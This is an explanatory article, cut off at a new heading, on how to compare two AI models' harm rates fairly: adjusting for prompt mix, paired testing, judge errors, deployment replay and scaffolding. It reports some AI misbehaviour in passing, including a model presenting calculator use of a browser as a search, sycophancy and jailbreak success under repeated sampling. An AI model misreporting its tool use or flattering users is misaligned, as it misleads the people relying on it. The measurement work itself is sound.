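# Choosing which prompt features to adjust for when comparing the harm rates of two AI models

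## Why harm rates from different prompt sets mislead

A large language model is a program that writes a response to a piece of text, called the prompt. Some responses are harmful, such as those that help someone commit fraud or that harass a person. Evaluators measure a model's harm rate by sending it a large set of prompts and calculating the share of its responses that a judge labels harmful. The judge can be a person or another model. Developers and outside researchers compare harm rates to decide which of two models is safer, or whether a new version improved on the last one.

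Comparing the harm rates of two models is fairly straightforward if both answered the same prompts, but often they did not. One rate may come from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test prompts, and the other from a sample of real user traffic. Or both may come from red teaming, where testers write prompts to provoke harmful behaviour, and each team wrote for the model it was testing. The gap between the two rates then reflects both how the models behave and what people asked them. Statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates at two hospitals, one of which takes sicker patients. They usually adjust for recorded features of the patients, which correspond here to features of the prompts. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the features, because adjusting for the wrong ones adds bias.

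### How a harm rate comes about

An evaluator takes a prompt from the prompt set, the model generates a response, and the judge marks the response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the average of those marks. "Model" here means the weights (the numbers that training produced) together with the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation) and the sampling settings (which control how random the wording is). The same weights with a stricter system prompt therefore count as a different model, and may well have a different harm rate.

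A harm rate depends on both the model and the prompt set. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attack success rates, the usual name for harm rates in red teaming, includes a case that shows how much the prompts alone can affect the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had compiled from large providers' usage policies. Chu's team had sent each prompt unaltered, taken one response, and reported rates from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, another small model. In some categories the rates reached 0.8 to 0.94.

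Those numbers are less alarming than they look because many of the prompts ask for nothing worse than tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts about political activities and found one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two where it clearly would not. Any model that answers ordinary questions will get a high harm rate on a list like that. A model whose developer used a list of only clearly harmful prompts will look safer, even if the two models behave identically.

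### Two models and two kinds of prompt

Suppose every prompt has a harmful purpose, which it either states openly (a blunt prompt) or conceals (a disguised prompt). Model A and model B each answered 1,000 prompts, with very different proportions of blunt and disguised ones.

| | Blunt prompts | Harmful responses | Disguised prompts | Harmful responses | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
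| Model A | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 40 (20%) | 5.6% |
| Model B | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 120 (15%) | 12.2% |

B's overall harm rate is more than double A's, even though B has the lower rate on both blunt and disguised prompts. B's total is worse because four fifths of its prompts were disguised, and disguised prompts draw far more harmful responses from both models. With an even mix of the two kinds, A's rate would be 11% and B's would be 8%. This kind of reversal, where a difference holds within every group but flips when the groups are pooled, is called Simpson's paradox.

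More data would not help. With 1,000 prompts per model the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the overall gap runs from about 4 to 9 percentage points, comfortably clear of zero. With 100,000 prompts each in the same proportions, the interval would close in on 6.6 points, and a reader who took the gap as a verdict on the models would be more confident of the wrong conclusion. (The within-kind percentages would be shaky at these sample sizes, two harmful responses out of 200 being very few. The example treats all four percentages as exact in order to keep sampling noise out of the way.)

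If the prompts are a fair sample of what each model's own users send, then 5.6% and 12.2% are the correct harm rates for the two deployments. B's deployment produces more than twice as many harmful responses per thousand prompts as A's, which is useful to know when staffing a complaints desk. But the reason may be B's users. Replacing B with A would raise the harm rate for those users from 12.2% to 16.4%.

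### The quantity to estimate

A fair comparison is easier to define precisely if we give every prompt two outcomes. Let Y(A) be the mark that the judge would give to A's response and Y(B) the mark that it would give to B's. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and when each prompt went to only one model, the log contains just one of the two. For example, if B responded harmlessly to a disguised prompt in its batch, Y(B) is 0 and Y(A) is missing. We can't determine from the harm rates of the two batches whether A would also have responded harmlessly to that prompt.

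*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, arranges evaluation data in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test item. A cell is empty if the model was never tested on that item. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a grid of 72 models by 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full because the older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions of the set. The empty cells are not a random selection, because newer models tend to be more capable, so which cells are empty is related to the scores. The grid for A and B has two rows and 2,000 columns, and exactly half of its cells are empty. If the prompts were saved, these cells can usually still be filled by running each prompt on the other model, unlike in medicine, where a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it.

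Next comes the choice of a target distribution, the mix of prompts for which the comparison is meant to hold. Call it q, and let q(x) be the share of prompts of kind x. Let h(A, x) and h(B, x) be the two models' harm rates on that kind. The estimand, which is the exact quantity that the analysis tries to estimate, is the difference between the harm rates on the target:

Δ(q) = Σ q(x) × [h(B, x) − h(A, x)], summed over the kinds x.

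This equals the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over prompts drawn from the target. On the even mix, it is 0.5 × (1 − 2) + 0.5 × (15 − 20) = −3 percentage points, and the minus sign means B is safer.

The calculation fills the blank cells with rates measured on other prompts. A's 20% comes from the 200 disguised prompts that A answered, and the formula applies it to all disguised prompts, including the 800 that only B answered. This is valid if A's disguised prompts are like B's in everything else that affects harm. The example assumes they are. With real logs, this assumption is the most likely to fail, because one batch of disguised prompts may be more skilfully written than another and nobody recorded the skill.

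The size of B's advantage also depends on the target mix of prompts. It would be 1 point if every prompt were blunt and 5 points if every prompt were disguised. The kind of prompt is therefore an effect modifier, a feature with which the gap between the models varies. Here B is safer at every mix, so the choice of target affects only how much safer B is. The choice would matter more if B did worse than A on blunt prompts. If B's rate on them were 4% instead of 1%, for example, B would be safer only where disguised prompts made up more than two sevenths of the mix (roughly 29%), and more harmful below that share. Which model is safer would then depend on the target, which has to be chosen to suit the purpose of the comparison.

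### Splitting the observed gap

B's observed harm rate is 6.6 points higher than A's (12.2% versus 5.6%), a gap that reflects both the models and the mix of prompts each received. Comparing each model's overall rate with the rate it would have on the target mix shows the effect of the prompts. If the target is the even mix, A's own prompts lowered its rate by 5.4 points, from 11% to 5.6%, and B's own prompts raised its rate by 4.2 points, from 8% to 12.2%. Together, these shifts moved the comparison 9.6 points against B. On the even mix, B's rate is 3 points lower than A's, so the observed gap is 9.6 − 3 = 6.6 points.

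With H(A) and H(B) for the overall rates, and H(A, q) and H(B, q) for the rates on the target, the identity is:

H(B) − H(A) = Δ(q) + {[H(B) − H(B, q)] − [H(A) − H(A, q)]}

The term in curly brackets is the part due to the mix. It vanishes if both prompt sets already have the target's proportions. The identity holds for any target, but the two parts change with it:

| Target distribution | A's rate | B's rate | Due to the models | Due to the mix |
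|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own mix (80% blunt) | 5.6% | 3.8% | −1.8 | +8.4 |
| Even mix | 11% | 8% | −3.0 | +9.6 |
| B's own mix (20% blunt) | 16.4% | 12.2% | −4.2 | +10.8 |

All three rows add up to 6.6 and are equally correct as arithmetic, so a statement such as "the prompts account for 9.6 points of the gap" is incomplete without a target.

Truong and Koyejo call a change in the mix of items covariate shift if the model's behaviour on any given item stays the same. They consider it the most common form of shift in AI evaluation and the most correctable. The example fits this description, because neither model changed between the rows of the table, and the rows differ only in how they weight the same four percentages. Their illustrations concern a single benchmark that is easier than the work a model will later do. Comparing two models on two prompt sets involves two shifts, and the totals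 in the example mislead so badly because these shifts run in opposite directions.

### A causal diagram

The reweighting above assumed that the kind of prompt should be adjusted for, which the table of counts cannot establish. A causal diagram can help, because to draw one the analyst must write down what affects what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagram for this example has three variables: the kind of prompt, which model answered, and whether the response was harmful. An arrow from the model to harm represents the effect under study. Another arrow runs from the kind of prompt to harm, because disguised prompts are harder. The third runs from the kind of prompt to the model that answered, because whatever process assigned prompts to models sent most of the disguised ones to B.

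Prompt difficulty confounds a comparison of two models when harder prompts go disproportionately to one of them. Truong and Koyejo diagram an ordinary benchmark in which difficulty affects the score, and they note that it does not confound the comparison there. They are right about that case, because nothing in their diagram links difficulty to which model is tested.

In causal inference notation, B's overall rate of 12.2% is P(harm | model = B), the probability of harm given that B answered. The estimand requires P(harm | do(model = B)), the probability of harm if every prompt in the target were sent to B. The two differ whenever the assignment of prompts to models is related to how hard the prompts are. The standard formula for getting from the first to the second averages the within-group rates over the distribution of the grouping feature. Δ(q) applies this formula to each model, then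 subtracts.

A grouping feature belongs in that formula only if it has the right position in the diagram. The full selection rules are too long to give here, but three positions matter most.

A *confounder* is a feature fixed before the response that is related to both which model answered and how likely harm is. In the example, the kind of prompt is a confounder, and adjusting for it changed the two models' harm rates from 5.6% versus 12.2% to 11% versus 8%.

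A *mediator* is something the model influences that in turn changes whether the outcome is harmful. Suppose both models received the same 1,000 opening messages, and "blunt" and "disguised" describe the user's second message, written in reaction to the model's first reply. B's replies lead 800 users to send a disguised second message, compared with 200 for A.

A *collider* is a variable affected by two others, and selecting or adjusting on it creates a false association between them. For example, a review queue might receive every disguised prompt and every exchange with a harmful response. Blunt prompts enter this queue only if they got a harmful response, so their harm rate in the queue is 100%, while the rate for disguised prompts is 20% or less. A reviewer who looks only at the queue would conclude that blunt prompts are the dangerous kind.

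The mediator case has the same counts as the first table but a different causal story, so it needs a different analysis. If B's first replies provoke disguised follow-ups, then its higher overall harm rate is a consequence of using B, and the fair comparison for anyone choosing between the two models is 12.2% for B against 5.6% for A. Adjusting for the kind of follow-up would credit B for coping well with disguised prompts that it had itself provoked. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, observes that educators have begun to use the paradox to show why causal considerations are necessary and statistical ones are not enough. The two cases here illustrate this, because no test on the counts could tell them apart. An analyst has to know whether the prompts came before or after the model's behaviour.

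### When two rates are comparable at all

Even a perfect adjustment for the prompts assumes that the two harm rates measure the same sort of thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often do not. They distinguish between describing the observed results and claiming that one model is less safe. The statement that B's judge marked 12.2% of responses harmful and A's marked 5.6% describes what happened. The claim that B is less safe also covers prompts outside the log and depends on what safety means. The observed rates are only evidence for that claim, which compares the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate.

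From this they derive two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are comparable. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other. However many patients enrolled, the difference would not be useful evidence about the drug. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand. This fails if the prompts do not represent the intended target or if the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on the other's. To make an estimand explicit, they ask evaluators to specify what counts as a success for the attacker, the distribution of harmful goals, the conditions of the test, and the rule for combining several tries at the same goal.

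Their main case depends on that last item, which is easy to overlook. In a 2023 study, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. For the established method, they took one response per harmful request. For their own, they took eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if the judge marked that response harmful. They were in effect comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate.

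Counting this way can have a very large effect. If a request has probability p of drawing a harmful response on one try, the probability of at least one harmful response in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%, so the model would fail almost every request under the second rule. Part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may still exist because the new method is better, but no one can tell how much from those two numbers.

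In addition to the algebra, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 requests, collecting 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The single-try rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all of them, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness. In a separate test on the 7B model, repeating unaltered requests 50 times gave a rate of 0.83, close to the 0.88 that Chu's team had reported for the strongest of 17 attack methods. The two studies used different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues don't conclude that repetition works as well as that attack. These are old models, but the arithmetic would be the same for any model whose responses vary from one try to the next.

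The same mismatch can arise between two models as easily as between two attack methods. Suppose A's developer tries each blunt prompt once and reports a harm rate of 2%, while B's developer tries each one ten times and counts it if any try draws a harmful response. If every prompt has a 1% chance of drawing harm from B on each try, B's reported rate will be 9.6%, nearly five times A's, although B is half as likely to respond harmfully on a single try. No formula can convert B's figure to a single-try rate, because the conversion depends on how the risk is spread across prompts, which an overall rate doesn't show. For example, if one prompt in a hundred always drew harm from B and the rest never did, B's single-try rate would still be 1%, but its rate over ten tries would also be 1%.

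Truong and Koyejo, who build on this argument, interpret the coherence condition strictly and require both sides to have the same goal distribution, counting rule and concept of success. The overall rates of A and B don't meet that requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues are slightly less strict. In an appendix on comparing one system's rates across areas of risk, such as crime and adult content, they point out that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts across areas, so a system may get easy prompts in one area and hard prompts in another. They still accept the comparison if each set of prompts reflects what users really send and the conclusion is about harm under typical use, not the system's vulnerability in some absolute sense. Applying the same reasoning to two models gives the complaints-desk reading of 5.6% and 12.2%. That reading is defensible, but most people who compare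 two harm rates want to know which model to choose for a given set of users, and the stricter rule seems right for that purpose.

A difference in prompts can be corrected when the log records the kind of each prompt, as in the even-mix calculation, which used four percentages. Correcting for a difference in counting rules requires a record of the outcome of every separate try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code frequently left out the computation. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the logged data were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

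## Running both models on the same prompts

The surest way to keep prompts from distorting a comparison is to give both models the same ones. If someone saved the 2,000 prompts in the example, an evaluator can send all of them to both models. A would respond harmfully to about 20 of the 1,000 blunt prompts and 200 of the 1,000 disguised ones, or 11% overall. B's figures would be about 10 and 150, or 8% overall. The evaluator can find this 3-point gap in B's favour without sorting the prompts into kinds.

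Sorting is unnecessary because the gap is now an average of Y(B) − Y(A), where each difference compares two responses to the same prompt. The prompt's topic, its language and its writer's skill are the same for both models, whether or not anyone recorded them. In the causal diagram, running both models on every prompt removes the arrow from the kind of prompt to the model, along with any arrow to the model from a feature the analyst left out.

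### Assigning prompts at random

Live users usually get one answer each, so an operator who compares models on live traffic has to choose which model answers each prompt. If the choice is random, it can't depend on how hard the prompt is, and the two batches differ only by chance. If the operator randomly assigned 1,000 of the example's 2,000 prompts to each model, each would get about 500 disguised prompts, and between 478 and 522 in 95% of such splits. An imbalance at the edge of that range shifts the gap between the models by about 0.7 points, compared with 9.6 points under the original assignment, which gave 200 disguised prompts to A and 800 to B. An ordinary confidence interval allows for this chance imbalance, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. For the same reason, analysts can still compare two developers' scores if each developer tested on a different random subset of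 one benchmark, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Some systems already make random choices that can help estimate effects. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) study how features of a chatbot's response, such as its tone, affect what the user does next. Chatbots generate responses partly at random, so the same query could have produced a warmer or colder reply. The paper shows that the effect of such a feature can be recovered even if unrecorded traits of the user influence both the reply and the outcome, as long as the log includes an alternative reply and its probability relative to the one shown. A product that randomly routes each prompt to A or B can be used to compare the models in a similar way if it logs the routing probabilities and neither is ever zero.

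After random assignment, the kind of prompt is no longer a confounder, but it still predicts harm. Adjusting for it corrects for any chance imbalance in the kinds of prompt each model received. In the example, this lowers the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its sampling error) from 1.31 points to 1.26. The gain is small because most of the variation in harm is within each kind of prompt. Covariates that predict harm better would lower the standard error more. Leaving out all covariates would make the comparison slightly less precise but would not bias it.

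### The variance of a paired difference

Sending every prompt to both models also reduces sampling noise. For two separate samples of n prompts each, the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) is the sum of two parts:

Var(separate) = [Var(Y(A)) + Var(Y(B))] / n

If both models answer the same n prompts, a third term enters:

Var(paired) = [Var(Y(A)) + Var(Y(B)) − 2 Cov(Y(A), Y(B))] / n

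The covariance, Cov, is positive when the prompts that draw harm from one model tend to draw it from the other. Miller splits each mark into the prompt's underlying chance of drawing harm from that model and the luck of the particular response. The luck is independent between the two models, so only the underlying chances can covary. If a shared sample contains unusually hard prompts, both rates go up and much of the error cancels in the subtraction. With two separate samples, one may be unusually hard while the other is not. In Miller's example, the two models' scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance by a third.

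With marks of 0 and 1, the paired variance reduces to (d − Δ²) / n, where d is the share of prompts on which the two models get different marks and Δ is the gap. Prompts on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. How much pairing helps in the example depends on how often the models get different marks on the same prompt, which the table of counts doesn't show. If all disguised prompts are equally risky, and all blunt prompts are as risky as each other, the models get different marks on 16% of the 2,000 prompts, and the standard error is 0.89 points, barely below the 0.93 for two separate samples of that size. If instead every prompt that draws harm from B also draws it from A, they differ on only 60 prompts, or 3%, and the standard error is 0.38. Real prompts probably fall between these extremes. Pairing takes no extra work once both sets of responses exist, and *Measuring all the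 noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as a general practice for that reason.

Evaluators can reduce the noise further by collecting several responses per prompt and averaging the marks. Miller calculates that if the chance of a positive mark is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two responses per prompt cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which prompts the test happened to include. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour. In one of his examples, it triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could reach.

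All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but red-team prompts often come in families, with one template reworded many times. If the 2,000 prompts were 200 templates in ten wordings each, and a given model always got the same mark on all ten, the test would have 200 independent items and its standard error would be about 3.2 times what the formulas give. Miller found a ratio of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Miller's formula accounts for this by adding up the products of deviations within each family. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to more than two models, using a regression with a separate baseline for each family. The regression assumes that prompts are equally similar in every family, whereas Miller's formula estimates the similarity directly from the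 data.

### A target that differs from the test

The 3-point gap is correct for an even mix of blunt and disguised prompts. Most users are not trying to hide anything, however, so a company might want to know the gap on traffic where only 1% of the harmful requests are disguised. B's advantage is 1 point on blunt prompts and 5 points on disguised ones, so on that traffic it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 points. Running both models on the same prompts removed the confounding, but the mix of prompts still differed from the company's traffic.

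A feature needs reweighting only if the gap between the models' harm rates varies with it and its distribution differs between the test and the target. The kind of prompt meets both conditions here. If long prompts raise both models' harm rates but B's advantage is 3 points at either length, a test with too many long prompts will overstate both rates but still measure the gap correctly. Language also needs no correction if B's advantage is larger in French than in English but French prompts make up the same share of each kind of prompt in the test as in the target. When prompts were assigned unevenly, the analyst had to worry about every confounder. Running both models on the same prompts usually shortens that list, though it can still include features that nobody recorded, such as how well a prompt is disguised.

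Whether a feature modifies the gap also depends on whether the analyst expresses the gap as a difference or a ratio. On the traffic with 1% disguised prompts, A's harm rate is 2.18% and B's is 1.14%. B's advantage in percentage points is about a third of what it was on the even mix, but B's harm rate has fallen from 73% of A's to about half. A team that counts incidents wants the difference in points, which also makes the reweighting a simple average.

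Sampling prompts directly from the target avoids reweighting but yields few prompts of the rarer kinds. In a sample of 2,000, only about 20 would be disguised, and A would respond harmfully to about four of them and B to about three, which is too few to learn much about disguised prompts. Evaluators therefore often oversample the rarer or harder kinds, report the gap for each, and weight the results by the target's shares, using the estimators described in the section on recorded features.

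### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI published a large-scale version of the same-prompt design in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model and pick a user message at random. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and have the new model write the next response. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels the response for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

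The data came from about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations across four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the last of these, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the actual rates. Over 60 combinations of category and deployment, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and largest errors of about ten times that. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Williams and his co-authors forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2.

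The correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some categories are far more common than others and a forecast can score well by ranking them correctly. A better test is whether the simulation predicts the new model's rates more accurately than assuming they equal the old model's. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the no-change assumption in 8 of 11.

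The team also separated the effect of changed traffic from the effect of an unrealistic test environment. They ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment and compared the result with its real rates, so any discrepancy had to come from the environment. Then they ran it on openings from GPT-5.2's deployment. Only the traffic differed between the two runs, so any difference in their results had to come from the traffic. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

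That number is encouraging for a forecast but still large for a comparison of models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories, so a change of traffic can move a rate more than a change of model does. The environment errors are also a reason to regenerate both models' responses. If an evaluator compares fresh responses from the new model with logged ones from the old, any flaw in the test environment affects only the new model's responses.

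Replay also covers only one response at a time, so it leaves out how a model's replies change what the user writes next. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Conversations that involved searching the web or editing files are harder to replay because they depend on things that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' replies, giving it access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool calls. With this access, the imitation was good enough that a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

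Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in production. The forecasts were off by roughly a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For six categories tied to agentic work, where a model carries out tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Few people used chatbots that way when WildChat was collected, so it largely lacks the prompts that set off those failures, and reweighting can't make up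 for missing prompts.

A forecast can get the absolute rates wrong and still rank two models correctly. Williams and colleagues checked this for WildChat and found that the forecast identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak support for choosing between two particular models of the same family.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison made with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Because every model received the same prompts, differences in prompts cannot explain Sheahan and Carroll's ranking, but bias in the judge might. GPT-5.4 Thinking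 comes from OpenAI, one of the four laboratories, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. When they repeated the exercise with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Judge errors that differ between models

A judge can be wrong more often about one model's responses than about the other's, and identical prompts are no protection against that. Let h be a model's true harm rate, t the share of its harmful responses that the judge marks harmful, and f the share of its harmless responses that the judge marks harmful by mistake. The measured rate m is then

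m = t × h + f × (1 − h)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that for the first model t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, while for the second t is 0.90 and f is 0.30. The judge misses more harm from the first model and raises more false alarms about the second, and overall accuracy hides the difference. Solving the formula for h gives the correction:

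h = (m − f) / (t − f)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the second, and both equal 50%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates t and f from responses that people have labelled.

Chouldechova and her co-authors cite evidence of such errors. In one study, two judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that model judges prefer their own outputs. When harm is rare, false alarms matter most, because nearly all the responses are harmless. On the traffic with 1% disguised prompts, the true harm rates are 2.18% for A and 1.14% for B. A judge that catches 90%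 of harmful responses from both models would rank them wrongly if its false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher for B.

Estimating t and f once and applying them to both models saves on human labels, which are expensive, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. With a single t and f, the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by (t − f). If the judge is better than chance, that divisor lies between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the measured gap and never changes its sign. This makes a gap in the wrong direction look more convincing. In the example with two equally harmful models, dividing by 0.60 would turn a spurious 14-point gap into one of 23 points.

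Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The outcome was correctness, but the algebra is the same for harm. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Estimating t and f separately for each model gave a gap close to zero and an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's responses and the formula divides by a number near zero. The best method started from the human-labelled rate for each model and used the judge only to refine it, relying on the judge less when the judge was poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler's advice is to label a sample of each model's responses, report the judge's error rates for each model, and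 weaken the claim if those rates are poor or differ much. That seems right for harm rates too, although a random sample of mostly harmless responses will contain few harmful ones from which to estimate t.

### Settings around the model

Many products wrap a model in a scaffold, software that breaks up tasks, calls tools or has the model check its own work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correct refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total. In one scaffold the model could call simple tools, and in another a second copy of the model criticised its draft. Each of these changed the average share of safe responses by less than one percentage point. The third, called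 map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 percentage points.

The averages hide changes that matter more for comparing models:

| Model | Safe responses, direct | Safe responses, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
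| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama 4 goes from last place to second, and from about 3 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 to nearly 13 ahead. The accompanying post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports that on the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% non-sycophantic answers while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 89.6% directly, but Gringras had no usable sycophancy data for it. Its average therefore leaves out the benchmark on which the other models did worst, and comparing it with theirs would again mean comparing results from different prompt sets.

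Part of the map-reduce effect comes from how the scaffold altered the questions. Most were multiple-choice, but the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options, so the calls that then worked on them received open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between the two formats, each with its own scoring method, moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Two models can thus receive different prompts inside a product even when the product is given identical ones, especially if each model splits up the task itself. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the map-reduce effect remains, at 5.6 points, when that model is excluded.

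Which settings to use depends on what the comparison is for. A company choosing between two finished products should test each with its own system prompt, filters and scaffold, because its users will use the complete product. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method made the weights safer should keep everything else the same. Results from questioning a model directly are only weak evidence about how a scaffolded product will behave.

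### When a rerun is impossible

Some comparisons have to rely on existing responses, for example because a developer has retired one of the models. Athey and colleagues note that providers have kept many old versions available for a time, but not all. If A is no longer available but its 1,000 prompts and responses were saved, an evaluator can still send those prompts to B and have one judge mark both sets of responses. In the example, B's rate would be about 3.8%, compared with 5.6% for A. This comparison is sound for A's mix of prompts, but not for B's.

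Privacy is a harder obstacle, because laboratories usually cannot share users' conversations with outsiders or with each other. This is why Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare models across companies. A laboratory could run its own models on its private logs, but privacy commitments may prevent it from sending the same conversations to a competitor.

Readers who have only published scores may be unable to rerun the models or re-mark their responses. If both developers used the same benchmark, readers can compare the two rates, but they cannot calculate the paired standard error unless someone reports how the two models' scores correlate across prompts, as Miller asks authors to do. They also cannot check whether the judge treated both models alike. If the developers used different prompts, readers can adjust only for the features reported alongside the scores.

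## Which prompt features to adjust for

An evaluator who can't rerun the models can correct for differences between the models' prompts only by using features in the logs. A chatbot's logs may hold dozens of features, from the prompt's language to the version of the user's app. Adjusting for all of them is a mistake because some add bias. Which features help depends mainly on the assignment, the process that decided which model answered which prompt.

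### How prompts reach a model

Each diagram below shows how a common form of assignment can link the model to harm through the prompts, even if the two models behave identically.

| Assignment | Path between model and harm |
|---|---|
| Users pick a model from a menu | model ← user's purpose → kind of prompt → harm |
| The company routes by subscription tier | model ← tier ← user's purpose → kind of prompt → harm |
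| The company routes by risk | model ← risk score ← kind of prompt → harm |
| B replaces A on its release date | model ← date → kind of prompt → harm |
| Each developer chooses a benchmark | model ← developer → benchmark → kind of prompt → harm |

A user who wants help with fraud may pick model B because of a rumour that it is easy to fool. The log doesn't contain the user's purpose, but on a first message the purpose can affect the response only through what the user types, unless the product also gives the model stored facts about the user. Adjusting for the prompt's content can therefore remove the bias from users choosing a model to suit their purpose. A label such as "disguised" describes the content only roughly, and the differences it misses still bias the comparison.

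The same fix works for routing by tier, but for a different reason. If every paying customer gets B and every free user gets A, the log contains the tier, but the analyst can't compare the models within a tier because only one model answered that tier's prompts. Release dates cause the same lack of overlap. All prompts went to B after the switch, so the analyst has to adjust for whatever changed in the prompts over time, such as a new way of disguising harmful requests that spread among users. Routing by risk score is easier to handle if the company saved the scores and the router sometimes sent prompts with the same score to different models.

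Benchmarks can differ a lot in their mix of topics. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts of three safety benchmarks into harm categories. Three models trained with a standard safety method gave harmful responses to 8.3% of the prompts about physical harm and 32.6% of those about economic harm. At those rates, switching 10% of a benchmark's prompts from physical to economic harm would raise its harm rate by 2.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3-point difference between A and B on the even mix. A developer's benchmark usually also has its own judge and counting rule, and adjusting for prompt features can't correct for those.

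### The back-door criterion

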